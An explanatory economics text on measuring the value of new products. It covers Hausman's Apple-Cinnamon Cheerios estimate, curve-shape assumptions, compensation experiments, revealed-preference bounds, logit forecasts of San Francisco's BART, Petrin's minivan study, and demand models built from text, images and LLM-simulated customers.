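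A launch can also change the prices of other products. After Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios launched, General Mills could charge more for Honey-Nut Cheerios, because some customers put off by the higher price would buy the new flavor instead. Hausman calculated that the price of Honey-Nut Cheerios would rise by about 8 cents, and that such increases would reduce consumers' gain to about $67 million a year. In a comment published with the article, the economist Timothy Bresnahan objected that this calculation holds rival companies' prices fixed. A new competitor usually leads rivals to cut their prices, which would add to consumers' gain. Hausman's scanner data began after the launch, so he couldn't check how prices had changed.

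### How the shape of the curve affects the answer

Two sales figures are not enough to tell whether the town's demand curve is a straight line. Economists often assume instead that the elasticity of demand is constant, so that a 1% price increase reduces sales by the same percentage at any price. A curve with a constant elasticity of about 3.1 also fits the town's data exactly, with 1,000 trips at $4 and 500 at $5. On this curve, demand never falls to zero however high the price, so the virtual price is infinite, but the area under the curve is finite.

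| Part of the area | Straight line | Constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Between $4 and $5 | $750 | $712 |
| Above $5 | $250 | $1,187 |
| Total daily gain | $1,000 | $1,899 |

The two curves nearly agree over the range of fares the council has tried, so almost all the difference comes from fares it has never charged.

Diewert and Feenstra give simple formulas for both cases. Let s be the new good's share of total spending and σ its elasticity of demand at the current price p, where people buy the quantity q. On a straight line, sales reach zero when the price has risen by p/σ. The area is then ½ × (p/σ) × q, and dividing it by total spending gives a gain of

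s / (2σ).

With constant elasticity, the gain is

s / (σ − 1),

provided that σ is greater than 1. The following table applies both formulas to a good that makes up 2% of spending.

| Elasticity | Gain with a straight line | Gain with constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67% | 4.00% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 2.00% |
| 3 | 0.33% | 1.00% |
| 6 | 0.17% | 0.40% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.22% |

Assuming constant elasticity always gives more than twice the gain, and the gap is widest for goods that people find hard to replace. As the elasticity falls toward 1, the gain grows without limit.

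Hausman found a large gap with his cereal data too. When he assumed a constant elasticity of substitution between brands, the estimated gain was about three times as high. He rejected this figure as unrealistic, mainly because the assumption makes every cereal an equally close substitute for every other. Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios is then no closer to Honey-Nut Cheerios than to shredded wheat, so the estimate greatly overstates the variety it adds.

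The gap was even wider for frozen juice. Diewert and Feenstra used three years of sales of 19 juice products at one grocery store near Chicago. Two of the products first appeared during that period. Assuming a constant elasticity of substitution, they estimated that the two arrivals made shoppers better off by 0.83% of their spending on frozen juice. With a quadratic utility function, which gives finite virtual prices, the estimate was 0.13%, about a sixth as much.

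The curves' behavior at high prices explains only a factor of about two. The rest arises because the quadratic function also implied demand about three times as elastic at the prices the store had charged. The choice of utility function can therefore affect the estimated slope of the demand curve as well as its extension to higher prices.

Neither estimate is clearly right. The first depends on a single elasticity for all the products. Diewert and Feenstra could estimate it very precisely, but it may not describe any particular product well. The second is more flexible, but they had to estimate 111 parameters from 680 observations, and many of these estimates were imprecise. They suspect that the constant-elasticity method overstates the gains from new products, but they think it is more practical for statistical offices.

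### The dispute over advertising

The slope of the demand curve is hard to measure even at ordinary prices, because stores choose what to charge. If a store raises its prices when demand is strong, shoppers will seem less sensitive to price than they are.

Hausman used prices in other cities to deal with this. He assumed that, apart from permanent differences between cities, prices in Boston and Chicago move together only because of shared costs. A price increase in Chicago is then evidence that costs have risen in Boston too, and is unrelated to how much people in Boston want the cereal. He could estimate how shoppers respond to price alone by comparing Boston's sales with the price changes it shares with other cities.

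Bresnahan accepted that Hausman had used the data to estimate which family cereals were close substitutes, but he doubted the assumption that prices in one city are unrelated to demand in another. A fad or a successful national advertising campaign would increase demand in Boston and Chicago at the same time. If stores in both cities responded by raising prices, Chicago's prices would be related to Boston's demand.

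Suppose shoppers buy 100 boxes of a cereal at $3 and would buy only 50 at $4. A national campaign then adds 30 boxes to demand just as stores raise the price to $4, so they sell 80. An economist who attributes the whole change to the price will conclude that each extra dollar reduces sales by 20 boxes instead of 50. If the demand curve is a straight line, the economist will estimate a virtual price of $8 instead of $5 and a gain from the cereal of $250 instead of $100. Bresnahan worked through the algebra for a simple market and found that national changes in demand cause errors in this direction, making a new product look harder to replace than it is.

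Hausman had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that supermarkets may set prices in advance and not adjust them to each week's demand, so an unexpected surge in demand would not affect prices. But Bresnahan thought it unwise to assume that retailers don't hear about a national campaign beforehand. Hausman also noted that the same technique had given much higher elasticities for brands of beer, between about 4 and 6.2, so it doesn't always make demand look unresponsive. This is weak evidence, since the true elasticities for beer could be higher still.

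The objection is especially serious for a new cereal. Hausman himself says that companies spend $20 million to $40 million on advertising and promotion in a brand's first year, and usually continue at that level for another year or two. His data begin in January 1990, the year after the launch, when this spending was probably still high.

In his 2003 article, Hausman defended the value of new products in a different way. A company pays for a launch only if it expects the profits to cover the cost, and it can't earn much profit on a product that shoppers would abandon after a small price increase. Suppose demand is a straight line and each unit costs c to make. The most profitable price satisfies p − c = p/σ, so the company's profit is

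(p − c)q = pq/σ.

The company's profit is twice the consumers' gain, which is pq/(2σ). If a company expects its profit to at least cover the cost of a launch, consumers can expect to gain at least half that cost. Hausman calls this the "invisible hand of imperfect competition".

The argument makes it hard to believe that new brands are usually worthless to shoppers, but it doesn't support a figure as high as $78 million a year. Even a launch that cost $100 million would guarantee consumers an expected gain of only $50 million over the product's whole life. Hausman also acknowledges that society as a whole may not benefit, because much of a new product's profit can come at the expense of other companies.

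### Paying people to give up a good

Economists can avoid the problems with market prices by running experiments in which they offer people money to stop using a product. *Experimental Economics and the New Commodities Problem* (Diewert, Fox and Schreyer, 2019) shows how to calculate a virtual price from the results.

Suppose a resident takes ten train trips a month at $4 each, and an experiment finds that she would give them up for a month in return for $30. She would also keep the $40 she now spends on fares. It would therefore take $70 worth of other goods to replace ten trips, or an average of $7 a trip, which Diewert and colleagues call the compensation price. The last trip she takes is worth about $4 to her, because she chooses to stop there. If the value of a trip falls in a straight line from the first to the last, the average is halfway between the two, and the first trip is worth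 about $10. In general,

virtual price ≈ 2 × compensation price − market price.

This is the virtual price after the launch. To estimate it for an earlier period, Diewert and colleagues adjust for the change in other prices. If these prices have risen 5% since then, the earlier virtual price was 10/1.05, or about $9.52. This step assumes that the resident's tastes haven't changed and that a higher income wouldn't alter the proportions in which she buys different goods. The first assumption is more plausible if little time has passed, so they recommend that statistical offices start tracking new products early.

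For a free product, such as a map app, the virtual price is twice the compensation price. Diewert and colleagues are unsure how accurate this is for truly new products. In earlier work with three other economists, Diewert and Fox argued that doubling underestimates the virtual price of innovative digital products with few substitutes. This would happen if, for example, people value their first few uses of the app far more than the rest, so that the value of each use doesn't fall in a straight line.

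An economist who wants only the total gain doesn't need the straight-line assumption, because the $30 already measures what the resident would lose. Statistical offices need the virtual price because their standard index formulas require a price for every good in both periods.

These experiments measure what a product is worth to people who have already adapted to it. A resident who sold her car after a train line opened might want $200 to go without the train for a month, even if she would have paid much less for a month of train service while she still had the car.

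### Lower bounds from consistent choice

Requiring only that a consumer's choices be consistent can put a lower limit on the virtual price, with no assumption about the shape of the demand curve. Blow and Crawford (1996), in *A revealed preference method for valuing new goods*, treat the new good's price before its launch as an unknown and look for the lowest value at which the consumer's purchases before and after the launch satisfy GARP.

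We can apply this to the resident whose weekly travel we followed earlier. In week 1 bus rides cost $1 and car trips cost $2, and she spent $10 on six bus rides and two car trips. Suppose a train opens in week 3, when every kind of trip costs $1, and she spends her $8 on four bus rides and four train trips. She could have bought her week 1 bundle again for exactly $8, so the new bundle is at least as good for her. GARP then requires that the new bundle would have cost at least $10 in week 1. If w is the virtual price of a train trip in that week,

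4 + 4w ≥ 10, so w ≥ 1.5.

A train fare below $1.50 in week 1 would make her choices inconsistent, even though she now pays $1. Any higher fare would also explain why she took no train trips, so her choices put no upper limit on the week 1 fare.

The bound is less informative if she has more to spend after the launch. If she had $10 in week 3 and bought five bus rides and five train trips, we could conclude only that w was at least $1. Blow and Crawford therefore show how to improve the bound with expansion paths, which indicate what she would have bought on other budgets.

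The bound is useful only if other prices also change. If the launch of the train is the only change and the resident's budget stays the same, the lower bound always equals the launch price. The data are then consistent with her gaining nothing from the train.

*A nonparametric method for valuing new goods* (Blow and Crawford, 2002) applies the method to the UK National Lottery to see how including it would affect measured inflation. *Valuing a new good* (Blow, 2004) illustrates it with data from a panel of consumers. *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (Banzhaf, 2024) uses revealed preference to bound the value of new options when people choose one of several alternatives, such as where to go fishing. Banzhaf took this approach partly because the usual random utility models, which give each person a separate random liking for every option, can imply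 unreasonably high values for new ones.

### Before the first sale

These methods can't help the council decide whether to build the railway. Before the train opens, there is no demand curve to extend, and researchers have no riders they could pay to stop riding. The formula s/(2σ) doesn't work either. The train's share of spending, s, is zero only because nobody can buy a ticket, and σ can't be estimated because nobody has responded to a change in the fare.

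Even a failed launch would provide more information. If the train ran at $4 and nobody took it, we could conclude that its virtual price was at most $4.

The cereal study has the same limit. Hausman's model has separate coefficients for each brand, and before 1989 there were no sales from which to estimate those for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. To predict its sales before its launch, an economist would have had to describe the cereal by features it shared with existing brands. Hausman doubted that this would work for such a product, because he could think of little to measure besides the amount of apple and cinnamon. When he had tried this approach with French champagnes, he never found a statistically significant effect of the bubbles on people's choices.

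## Predicting demand for a never-sold product from its characteristics

In the 1950s and 1960s, the economists W. M. Gorman and Kelvin Lancaster developed the idea that people value a product for its measurable characteristics, such as travel time and cost. On this view, a new product combines familiar characteristics in a new way, and economists can work out its value from what people gave up for those characteristics in other products. For example, residents of a town without a train have already paid for some of what a train would offer, such as a faster trip or a shorter walk.

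Suppose a shopper cares only about protein and carbohydrate. One food supplies 10 grams of protein and 30 grams of carbohydrate for $1. Another supplies 30 grams of protein and 10 grams of carbohydrate for $3. She buys both. A new food with 20 grams of each nutrient is worth exactly $2 to her, because half a portion of each old food gives her the same nutrients for $2.

We could not identify the train's value earlier because we treated the train as a separate good, unrelated to buses or cars. If people care only about features, the same weights on time and cost apply to all three.

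Unlike the shopper, who combines different foods, a commuter usually has to choose either the car or the bus for a trip. Economists therefore need a model of how people pick a single option from a menu.

### The logit model

McFadden began work on such a model in 1965, when a graduate student asked him to help explain how California's highway department chose routes for freeways. He gave each route a score that depended on features such as its construction cost, its length and the parkland it would take.

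If option i has features x_i1, x_i2 and so on, its score is

V_i = β_1 x_i1 + β_2 x_i2 + …, or β·x_i for short.

Each weight β is the amount that one more unit of a feature adds to the score. People also care about things the researcher hasn't measured, so a person's utility from option i is V_i plus a random term. If the random terms are independent across options and all follow a certain distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), the probability that she chooses option i is

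P_i = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j),

where the sum covers every option on the menu. This is the logit model. As TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* points out, exp(V) is always positive and rises with V. Every option therefore has some chance of being chosen, and a higher score means a better chance.

When we divide one option's probability by another's, the sum cancels:

P_i / P_j = exp(V_i − V_j).

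The ratio depends only on the two options, whatever else is on the menu. This property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

IIA turns the wide bounds from the town's two kinds of district into a single number. Where residents could drive or take the bus, 70% drove, so there were 3/7 as many bus riders as drivers. Where they could drive or cycle, 60% drove, so there were 2/3 as many cyclists as drivers. If these ratios stay the same when the council provides both services, the share who drive is

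1 / (1 + 3/7 + 2/3) = 21/44, or about 48%.

The random utility model alone allowed any share of drivers from 30% to 60%. Logit gives 48% by adding an assumption about the random terms, which we can test with choices from a third menu. Logit implies that where cars are banned, 9 out of 23 people, or 39%, would take the bus. If 80% took it instead, as we supposed earlier, at least half the residents would drive when all the options were available, so logit's 48% would be wrong.

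### Red buses and blue buses

Logit fails when two options are nearly the same. Suppose half the town's residents drive and half take a red bus. The council then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its color. IIA requires the numbers of drivers and red-bus riders to remain equal, and the two buses have the same score, so logit predicts that a third of residents will choose each option. But drivers have no reason to switch to a bus because it is a different color. Half the residents would still drive, and the bus riders would split between the two buses.

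The error comes from treating the random terms as independent. Someone who dislikes the red bus for a reason the researcher hasn't measured, such as crowding, dislikes the blue bus for the same reason. The economists John Chipman and Gerard Debreu published examples of this kind in 1960, before McFadden started on his model.

Hausman and Wise (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model that allows the random terms to be correlated. Such models have since become common. But IIA is convenient for forecasting demand for a new option, because the forecaster needs only the option's score, not which existing options it most resembles.

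### Which new options the data can value

The score of a new option depends on the weights β, which the forecaster has to estimate from old choices. Taking logarithms of the ratio above gives

ln(P_i / P_j) = β·(x_i − x_j).

Old choices reveal the value of the differences in features among the options people chose from, and of any weighted sum of those differences. A new option's value relative to an existing one is identified only if the difference between their features is such a weighted sum, a requirement called the span condition.

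Suppose the town has a slow bus that takes 40 minutes and an express that takes 20. They cost the same and leave from the same stop, a five-minute walk from everyone's home. If 73% of riders choose the express, its score is higher by ln(73/27) ≈ 1. The buses differ only by 20 minutes on board, so each minute on board subtracts 0.05 from the score.

The council plans a train that costs the same as the buses and takes 10 minutes. If it also leaves from a point five minutes' walk away, its score is 0.5 higher than the express's, and logit predicts that 55% of riders will take it. But suppose the station is 15 minutes' walk away. The train then differs from the express by 10 fewer minutes on board and 10 more minutes on foot. The two buses never differed in walking time, so no multiple of the difference between them includes any extra walking. Every weight on walking fits the old records equally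 well:

| Effect of a minute's walk on the score | Share choosing the express before the train | Predicted share for the train |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 55% |
| −0.05, the same as a minute on board | 73% | 42% |
| −0.15, three times a minute on board | 73% | 21% |

If we assume only that nobody enjoys extra walking, the train's share could be anything from almost zero to 55%.

The general proof works the same way. When a new difference in features is a weighted sum of old ones, its value is the same weighted sum of their values, which we already know. Otherwise, by linear algebra, there is a set of weights γ that gives zero for every old difference but not for the new one. We can add any multiple of γ to β without changing any prediction about the old menus, and by choosing the multiple we can give the new option any score we like.

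The condition can hold even if we don't know the weight on each feature separately. Suppose the express is 20 minutes faster than the slow bus and costs $2 more. From choices between them, we can learn only the combined value of saving 20 minutes and paying $2 more. If a train from the same stop is 10 minutes faster than the express and costs $1 more, both differences are half as large, so its value is still identified. If the train instead costs the same as the express, its value is not identified, because we can't separate the value of saving time from the effect of a higher fare.

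Even when the condition holds, the forecast relies on the score being linear. No bus in the town takes less than 20 minutes, so the value of cutting the trip to 10 minutes has to be extrapolated, just as a straight line was used to extrapolate from a $5 payment to a $10 one.

### The forecast for San Francisco's new railway

McFadden wanted to test logit on an entirely new way to travel, so he studied the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), which was under construction around San Francisco. Planners at the time mostly used gravity models, which predict the number of trips between two zones of a city from the zones' sizes and the travel time between them. McFadden considered these models too coarse to predict the effect of a new railway, so his team modeled individual commuters' choices instead, under the motto "Zones don't travel; people travel." They surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973,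 and interviewed people again in 1975, when BART was running.

McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, reports that the team forecast BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work, and it carried 6.2%. The official forecast was about 15%. Melvin Webber, who introduced McFadden's article in ACCESS Magazine, adds that BART initially forecast 258,500 riders for 1975 but carried 131,400.

The three percentages have become a standard success story, which Henderson repeats in a short biography of McFadden. But McFadden says that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and how many would still use buses once BART was running. *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* also quotes him calling the team lucky to be so accurate, given the standard errors of its forecasts. The standard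 error for BART's share was 2.5 percentage points, so an actual share of 2% or 11% would also have been within two standard errors of the forecast.

Another member of the team, Kenneth Train, described a much less successful forecast in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977). He estimated a logit model from the choices of 771 workers surveyed before BART opened, of whom 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. The estimated weights implied that a worker who took home $10 an hour would pay about $24 to avoid an hour of walking and about $9 to avoid an hour on a bus.

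To forecast BART's share, he also had to account for features he hadn't measured, such as comfort and the risk of crime. Logit models usually do this with a constant for each option, which raises or lowers its score by a fixed amount. A constant specific to the new option can never meet the span condition, because no earlier option had it. He therefore had to reuse the bus constants, treating driving to BART like driving to a bus, and walking or taking a bus to BART like walking to a bus.

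He then applied the model to a sample of workers interviewed after BART opened:

| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.19% | 59.53% |
| Sharing a car | 20.95% | 21.57% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.37% | 10.71% |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.20% | 1.42% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.53% | 0.63% |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.82% | 0.94% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.94% | 5.20% |

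The forecast share of people walking to BART was about 12 times the actual share. Correcting this by lowering that option's score equally for everyone would mean subtracting at least ln(7.53/0.63) ≈ 2.5, which in this model is the same as adding 36 minutes of walking to each round trip. The forecast for public transport as a whole was 25.9%, compared with an actual share of 18.9%.

### Why the two accounts differ

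The three BART rows add up to a forecast of 12.3% and an actual share of 6.8%, which don't match McFadden's 6.3% and 6.2%. A second calculation in the 1977 paper explains the difference. After seeing how wrong the forecast for walking to BART was, Train removed that option from everyone's available choices, dropped the four workers who had chosen it, and computed the forecast again.

| Way of getting to work | Forecast, all options | Actual, all options | Forecast, without walking to BART | Actual, without walking to BART |
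|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

McFadden's figures are identical to the last two columns in every row. The famous 6.3% is therefore the BART forecast with its least accurate part left out. The weights came from choices people made before BART opened, but nobody could have known in advance which option to exclude.

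With all the options included, the logit model's forecast was 1.8 times the actual share. BART's own forecast of total ridership was about twice the actual number, so the model was only slightly better in proportional terms. This comparison is inexact because the model's forecast covered workers' trips, while BART's covered all riders. The model's 12.3% was a modest improvement on the official forecast that BART would carry 15% of trips to work.

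Excluding the option of walking to BART was a legitimate way to test the rest of the model. Under IIA, removing one option doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others, so the remaining forecasts should still hold among people who don't walk to BART. They were fairly accurate. The model also distinguished between individuals, giving the 39 remaining BART riders an average 29% probability of using BART, compared with 5% for everyone else. This is better evidence for the model than the close match between 6.3% and 6.2%, which could easily have been luck.

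### Three suspects

Train considered three explanations for the errors in the full forecast.

The first was that IIA had failed. The five ways of using public transport resemble one another, and the red-bus example shows that logit then predicts too many passengers. He tested this with two models in which a worker first chooses between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then picks a particular bus or BART option. The first choice depends only on the public transport option the worker is most likely to use in one model, and on a combined score for all available public transport options in the other.

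| Model | Overestimate of public transport use |
|---|---|
| Logit | 37% |
| Two steps, most likely option | 35% |
| Two steps, combined score | 22% |

He concluded that IIA was not the main cause, though it might have contributed. That conclusion is fair, but the combined score removed about two-fifths of the error, so IIA's contribution may not have been small.

The second suspected cause was that BART had features peculiar to it. If an important feature of BART was missing from every earlier option, the value of that feature could not be estimated from earlier choices, which is the span condition in practice. The same problem would arise if people valued a familiar feature differently on BART. For example, a minute on board might bother them less because the trains were more comfortable than buses, and a minute's walk might bother them more because large parking lots surrounded many stations.

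He looked for such differences by estimating new models from choices made after BART opened. He found no significant difference between BART and buses in how people valued time on board, walking time or either kind of waiting time. But the sample included only 43 BART riders, four of whom had walked to the station, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The small sample also makes it hard to check McFadden's view that the team had overestimated people's willingness to walk.

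The constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the constant for walking to a bus, though the forecast had assumed the two were equal. Something the model left out must have made walking to BART less attractive. But the result doesn't identify the missing feature, and it is close to a restatement of the original error. When a logit model has a separate constant for an option, estimation sets that constant so that the option's predicted share matches its actual share, and hardly anyone in the sample had walked to BART.

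A third possible source of error was the data on walking times. The researchers had taken these from computer simulations of the transport network, which existed only for 1965 and for a planned 1980 system. To represent 1975, they removed the planned bus lines that didn't exist yet, but forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining stops. Average walking time to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the earlier sample as in the later one, although the bus system had hardly changed.

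Understated walking times would make buses look too attractive but would have little effect on the forecast for driving to BART, since planners knew where the stations would be. The errors that remained after he excluded walking to BART fit this pattern. The forecast for buses was too high, at 14.9% instead of 12.2%, while the forecast for driving to BART was almost exact, at 5.29% instead of 5.23%. The walking times to BART were fairly accurate, which suggests that bad data were not the main reason for the error in the forecast for walking to BART.

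He blamed the mispredictions mainly on the peculiar features of walking to BART and on the walking-time data. He called this conclusion tentative, because his colleagues were still calculating the correct times by hand.

Poor data about the circumstances of a choice can make a forecast inaccurate even when the model of people's tastes is sound. Pathak and Shi tested forecasts of school choice and found that their choice models performed inconsistently, largely because they had mispredicted the applicants' characteristics. When they used the actual characteristics, the models predicted choices better than simpler methods did, and re-estimating the models with the new choices did not significantly improve their accuracy. The BART test avoided this source of error because it used the characteristics of workers interviewed after the opening. A council forecasting ridership before it builds a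 railway would also have to predict who will be commuting when the line opens.

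## Differences in taste and features that no existing product has

The basic logit model assumes that everyone puts the same weight on each feature. If a student and a parent of three face the same travel options, their choices can differ only because of their random terms. But the student may care mostly about the fare and the parent about room for a stroller, and these differences affect who would switch to a new product.

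In 1995 the economists Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes published a model that lets these weights vary, and it is now a standard tool for estimating demand. As Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (2003) write it in *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data*, person i's utility from product j is

u_ij = Σ_k β_ik x_jk + ξ_j + ε_ij.

- x_jk is the amount of feature k in product j, and β_ik is person i's own weight on that feature. These weights are called random coefficients. They can depend on things the analyst knows about a person, such as her income, and on things the analyst doesn't know, such as how far she drives.
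- ξ_j is the product's unmeasured quality, such as its styling or reputation, which adds the same amount to everyone's utility.
- ε_ij is the random term from the logit model, person i's separate liking for product j.

The analyst can't observe each person's weights but can estimate how widely they vary. *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products* (Petrin, 2002) gives the example of three cars that differ only in interior space, two roomy and one smaller, each with a third of the market. If one roomy car disappears and the other's share rises to two-thirds, buyers of the roomy cars must care more about space than buyers of the smaller car do. If the two remaining cars instead split the market equally, there is no evidence that tastes for space differ.

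### Assumptions about a product that doesn't exist

For a product already on sale, the analyst chooses ξ so that the predicted market share equals the actual one. A product that doesn't exist has no market share, so the analyst has to assume a value for ξ. This assumption matters because adding 1 to ξ multiplies each person's odds of choosing the new product over any other by about 2.7.

Researchers usually assume that each person draws a new random term ε for the new product, from the same distribution as for existing products. Under this assumption, even an exact copy of an existing product adds value, because each person gets another chance at a high draw.

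The red and blue buses illustrate the effect. Suppose an extra dollar of cost lowers utility by 0.2. In the plain logit model, everyone gives driving and the red bus the same score. In the random-coefficients model, half the residents score the red bus 3 points above driving and half score it 3 points below. Both models predict that half the residents drive. The council then adds the identical blue bus.

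| Model | Share who still drive | Average value of the blue bus |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 33% | $2.03 per trip |
| Random coefficients | 47% | $1.79 per trip |
| No random term | 50% | $0 |

Random coefficients nearly correct the forecast of how many people drive, but they barely reduce the estimated value of the blue bus. In the model, people who like buses now choose between two buses, each with its own random term, and take the one with the higher term.

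In the plain logit model, the gain per buyer from a product with market share s is

−ln(1 − s) / (αs),

where α is the utility of a dollar and other prices stay the same. When s is small, this is close to 1/α. The model therefore assigns almost the same value per buyer to every product with a small market share, whatever its features.

### The value of the minivan

Chrysler launched the Dodge Caravan, its first minivan, in 1984 and sold 170,000 that year. Ford had considered a similar vehicle in the early 1970s, but its managers worried about losing station wagon sales. Petrin estimated how much money the 1984 buyers would have needed to be as well off without minivans, and split that amount into the part due to the random term and the part due to everything else. The figures are in 1982–84 dollars, and the average minivan cost $8,722.

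| Model | Average compensation | Part from features and quality | Part from the random term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | $13,652 | −$81,469 | $95,121 |
| Plain logit, corrected for the link between price and quality | $7,414 | −$44,249 | $51,663 |
| Random coefficients | $3,171 | −$820 | $3,991 |
| Random coefficients and buyer demographics | $1,247 | $851 | $396 |

The plain logit figures contain almost no information about minivans. The estimates of α were 0.07 and 0.13 per thousand dollars, so 1/α is about $14,300 and $7,700, close to the compensation in the first two rows. The model would have given a similar figure for any other car with a small market share.

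The split between the two parts is also implausible. Most households don't buy a new vehicle in a given year, so plain logit rates the minivan far below buying nothing. It can then explain a sale only by a very large random liking for minivans on the buyer's part.

Random coefficients reduced the problem, but Petrin's model, estimated at this stage from market-level data alone, implied that the average minivan buyer earned $99,018. The actual average was $39,476. In the model, a dollar matters less to richer people, so the same random taste is worth more dollars to them.

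He then added averages from a household survey, such as the average family size of buyers of each type of vehicle. Minivan buyers' households averaged 3.86 people, compared with 2.58 for all American households. With this information, the model could attribute more of the minivan's appeal to the needs of large families. The compensation fell from $3,171 to $1,247 because the part due to the random term fell by $3,595, while the part due to features and quality rose by only $1,671.

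Using this last model, Petrin estimated that minivans produced a total gain of $2.9 billion from 1984 to 1988, of which consumers received $2.8 billion. In 1984, about 43% of consumers' gain went to people who didn't buy a minivan but paid less for other vehicles because of the new competition. These totals are much more credible than the plain logit figures would be, though the random term still accounts for almost a third of the average buyer's $1,247 gain.

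Petrin's minivan study, like Hausman's cereal study, relies on sales after the launch because his model has separate coefficients for minivans, including one for how their appeal varies with family size.

### Asking buyers for their second choice

Another way to learn how tastes vary is to ask buyers what they would have bought if their first choice had been unavailable. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes used answers to this question from a General Motors survey of people who had bought new vehicles in 1993. They had 37,500 responses covering 203 models. If people who buy one minivan usually name another as their second choice, some people must like minivans much more than others do.

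Berry and colleagues could not estimate their full model without the second choices, because very different parameter values fitted the data almost equally well. Adding the second choices made most of the estimates precise. They also tested a logit model in which tastes varied only with measured traits such as age and income. It predicted that a Ford full-size pickup would be the most popular replacement for every car they examined.

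The full model correctly predicted the most common second choice for 9 of 17 vehicles, and its prediction was among the three most common for 15 of them. This is weaker evidence than a forecast would be, because the model was estimated partly from the same second choices.

It is also hard to infer from second choices what a product is worth in dollars. Each model had only one price in the data, so Berry and colleagues could not estimate how buyers respond to price from the survey alone. They estimated the average price coefficient at −3.58 when they assumed that manufacturers set prices to maximize profit, and at −11 when they instead used the General Motors staff's view of how total car sales respond to prices. The predicted replacements were almost the same under both estimates.

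They then predicted demand for two luxury sport utility vehicles that did not exist in 1993, one from Mercedes and one from Toyota. They gave both vehicles the measured features of the Ford Explorer, the best-selling vehicle of this type. They set the Toyota's unmeasured quality to the average for Toyota's existing cars, and based the Mercedes's on the cheaper Mercedes cars. They set prices in a similar way, at $30,240 for the Toyota and about $3,500 more for the Mercedes.

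The model predicted that the Mercedes would sell about a third as many vehicles as the Explorer, mostly at the expense of other sport utility vehicles. The Toyota would need a price cut of about $1,000 to match it. Mercedes later launched such a vehicle, and observers considered it a success. But Berry and colleagues say they could not compare the forecast precisely with actual sales, because other new models and economic shocks had also changed the market.

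The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that a company's reputation for cars carries over to a different type of vehicle. Forecasters made a similar assumption about BART when they reused the constants for buses, and it failed badly for people who walked to the station.

### Dropping the random term

A more direct remedy is to remove ε from the model, so that utility depends only on features, personal weights and unmeasured quality. Economists call this a pure characteristics model. In it, a new product adds value only if someone prefers its combination of features, quality and price to everything already on sale, so an exact copy of an existing product adds no value.

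A model without ε can err in the opposite direction. If the blue bus cost one cent more than the red one, the model would predict that nobody takes it. Small errors in measured features can therefore cause large errors in forecasts. People also have real tastes that no list of features captures, and the model may give those tastes no value. Removing ε also doesn't help the analyst choose ξ for a new product.

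### Features learned from text and images

All these models need a list of features, which the analyst usually chooses. Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025), in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, cite Hausman's example of champagne bubbles and propose replacing the list with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts or images so that similar items get similar numbers. The researchers compress the embeddings into a few numbers per product and give each person random weights on them.

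In an experiment to test the method, 9,265 people each chose one of ten books, then made a second choice from the other nine. The researchers estimated each model from first choices alone and measured its error in predicting second choices.

| Source of features | Reduction in error compared with plain logit |
|---|---|
| Book titles | 4.3% |
| Cover images | 7.0% |
| Standard attributes, such as length and year | 11.7% |
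| Plot descriptions | 17% |
| Customer reviews | 23% |

This is a fairer test than the one for cars, because the second choices were not used in the estimation. The best model still made large errors. Among people who first chose the fantasy novel *The Ashes & The Star-Cursed King*, 52% picked another fantasy novel next, but the review-based model predicted only 22%. The choices were hypothetical, since nobody had to buy a book.

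Compiani and colleagues also applied the method to 40 product categories on Amazon. It fitted purchases better than plain logit in every category, but they had no second-choice data to check its predictions against.

Embeddings are imperfect measures of what buyers care about. Christensen and Compiani (2026), in *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*, show that when an embedding is a poor measure, the estimated model gives it little weight and its predictions move back toward those of plain logit. They correct the predictions using the pattern of the model's errors on observed choices. In the book experiment, this raised the rate of correctly identifying a book's closest substitute from 40% to 70%.

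Removing a book is easier than adding one, however. The researchers estimate a separate constant for each book's average popularity from the choices people make when the book is available, so an unpublished book has no such constant. It also has no customer reviews, which were the best source of features. Compiani and colleagues advise building the embedding of a hypothetical product from marketing material or early retail listings.

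They also warn against using the method to predict the effects of a design change. The self-help books in the experiment had similar covers, with black and white text on yellow backgrounds, so a cover's embedding helps predict which books attract the same readers. But putting a yellow cover on a fantasy novel would not make it a substitute for a self-help book. To predict the effect of a redesign, researchers would need to know how the design itself changes demand.

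### Language models as simulated buyers

Some researchers skip the list of features and ask a language model to answer as a customer would. In *LLM-SAA*, Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers lead to good business decisions. They compared each decision's payoff with that of the best decision possible with full knowledge of real customers' preferences.

One task was to choose two of ten kinds of sushi to offer. Choices based on customers simulated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, achieved 96% of the best possible payoff. Choices based on the rankings of five real people achieved 91%, and those based on random rankings achieved 71%. But choices based on customers simulated by GPT-5-mini achieved only 69%.

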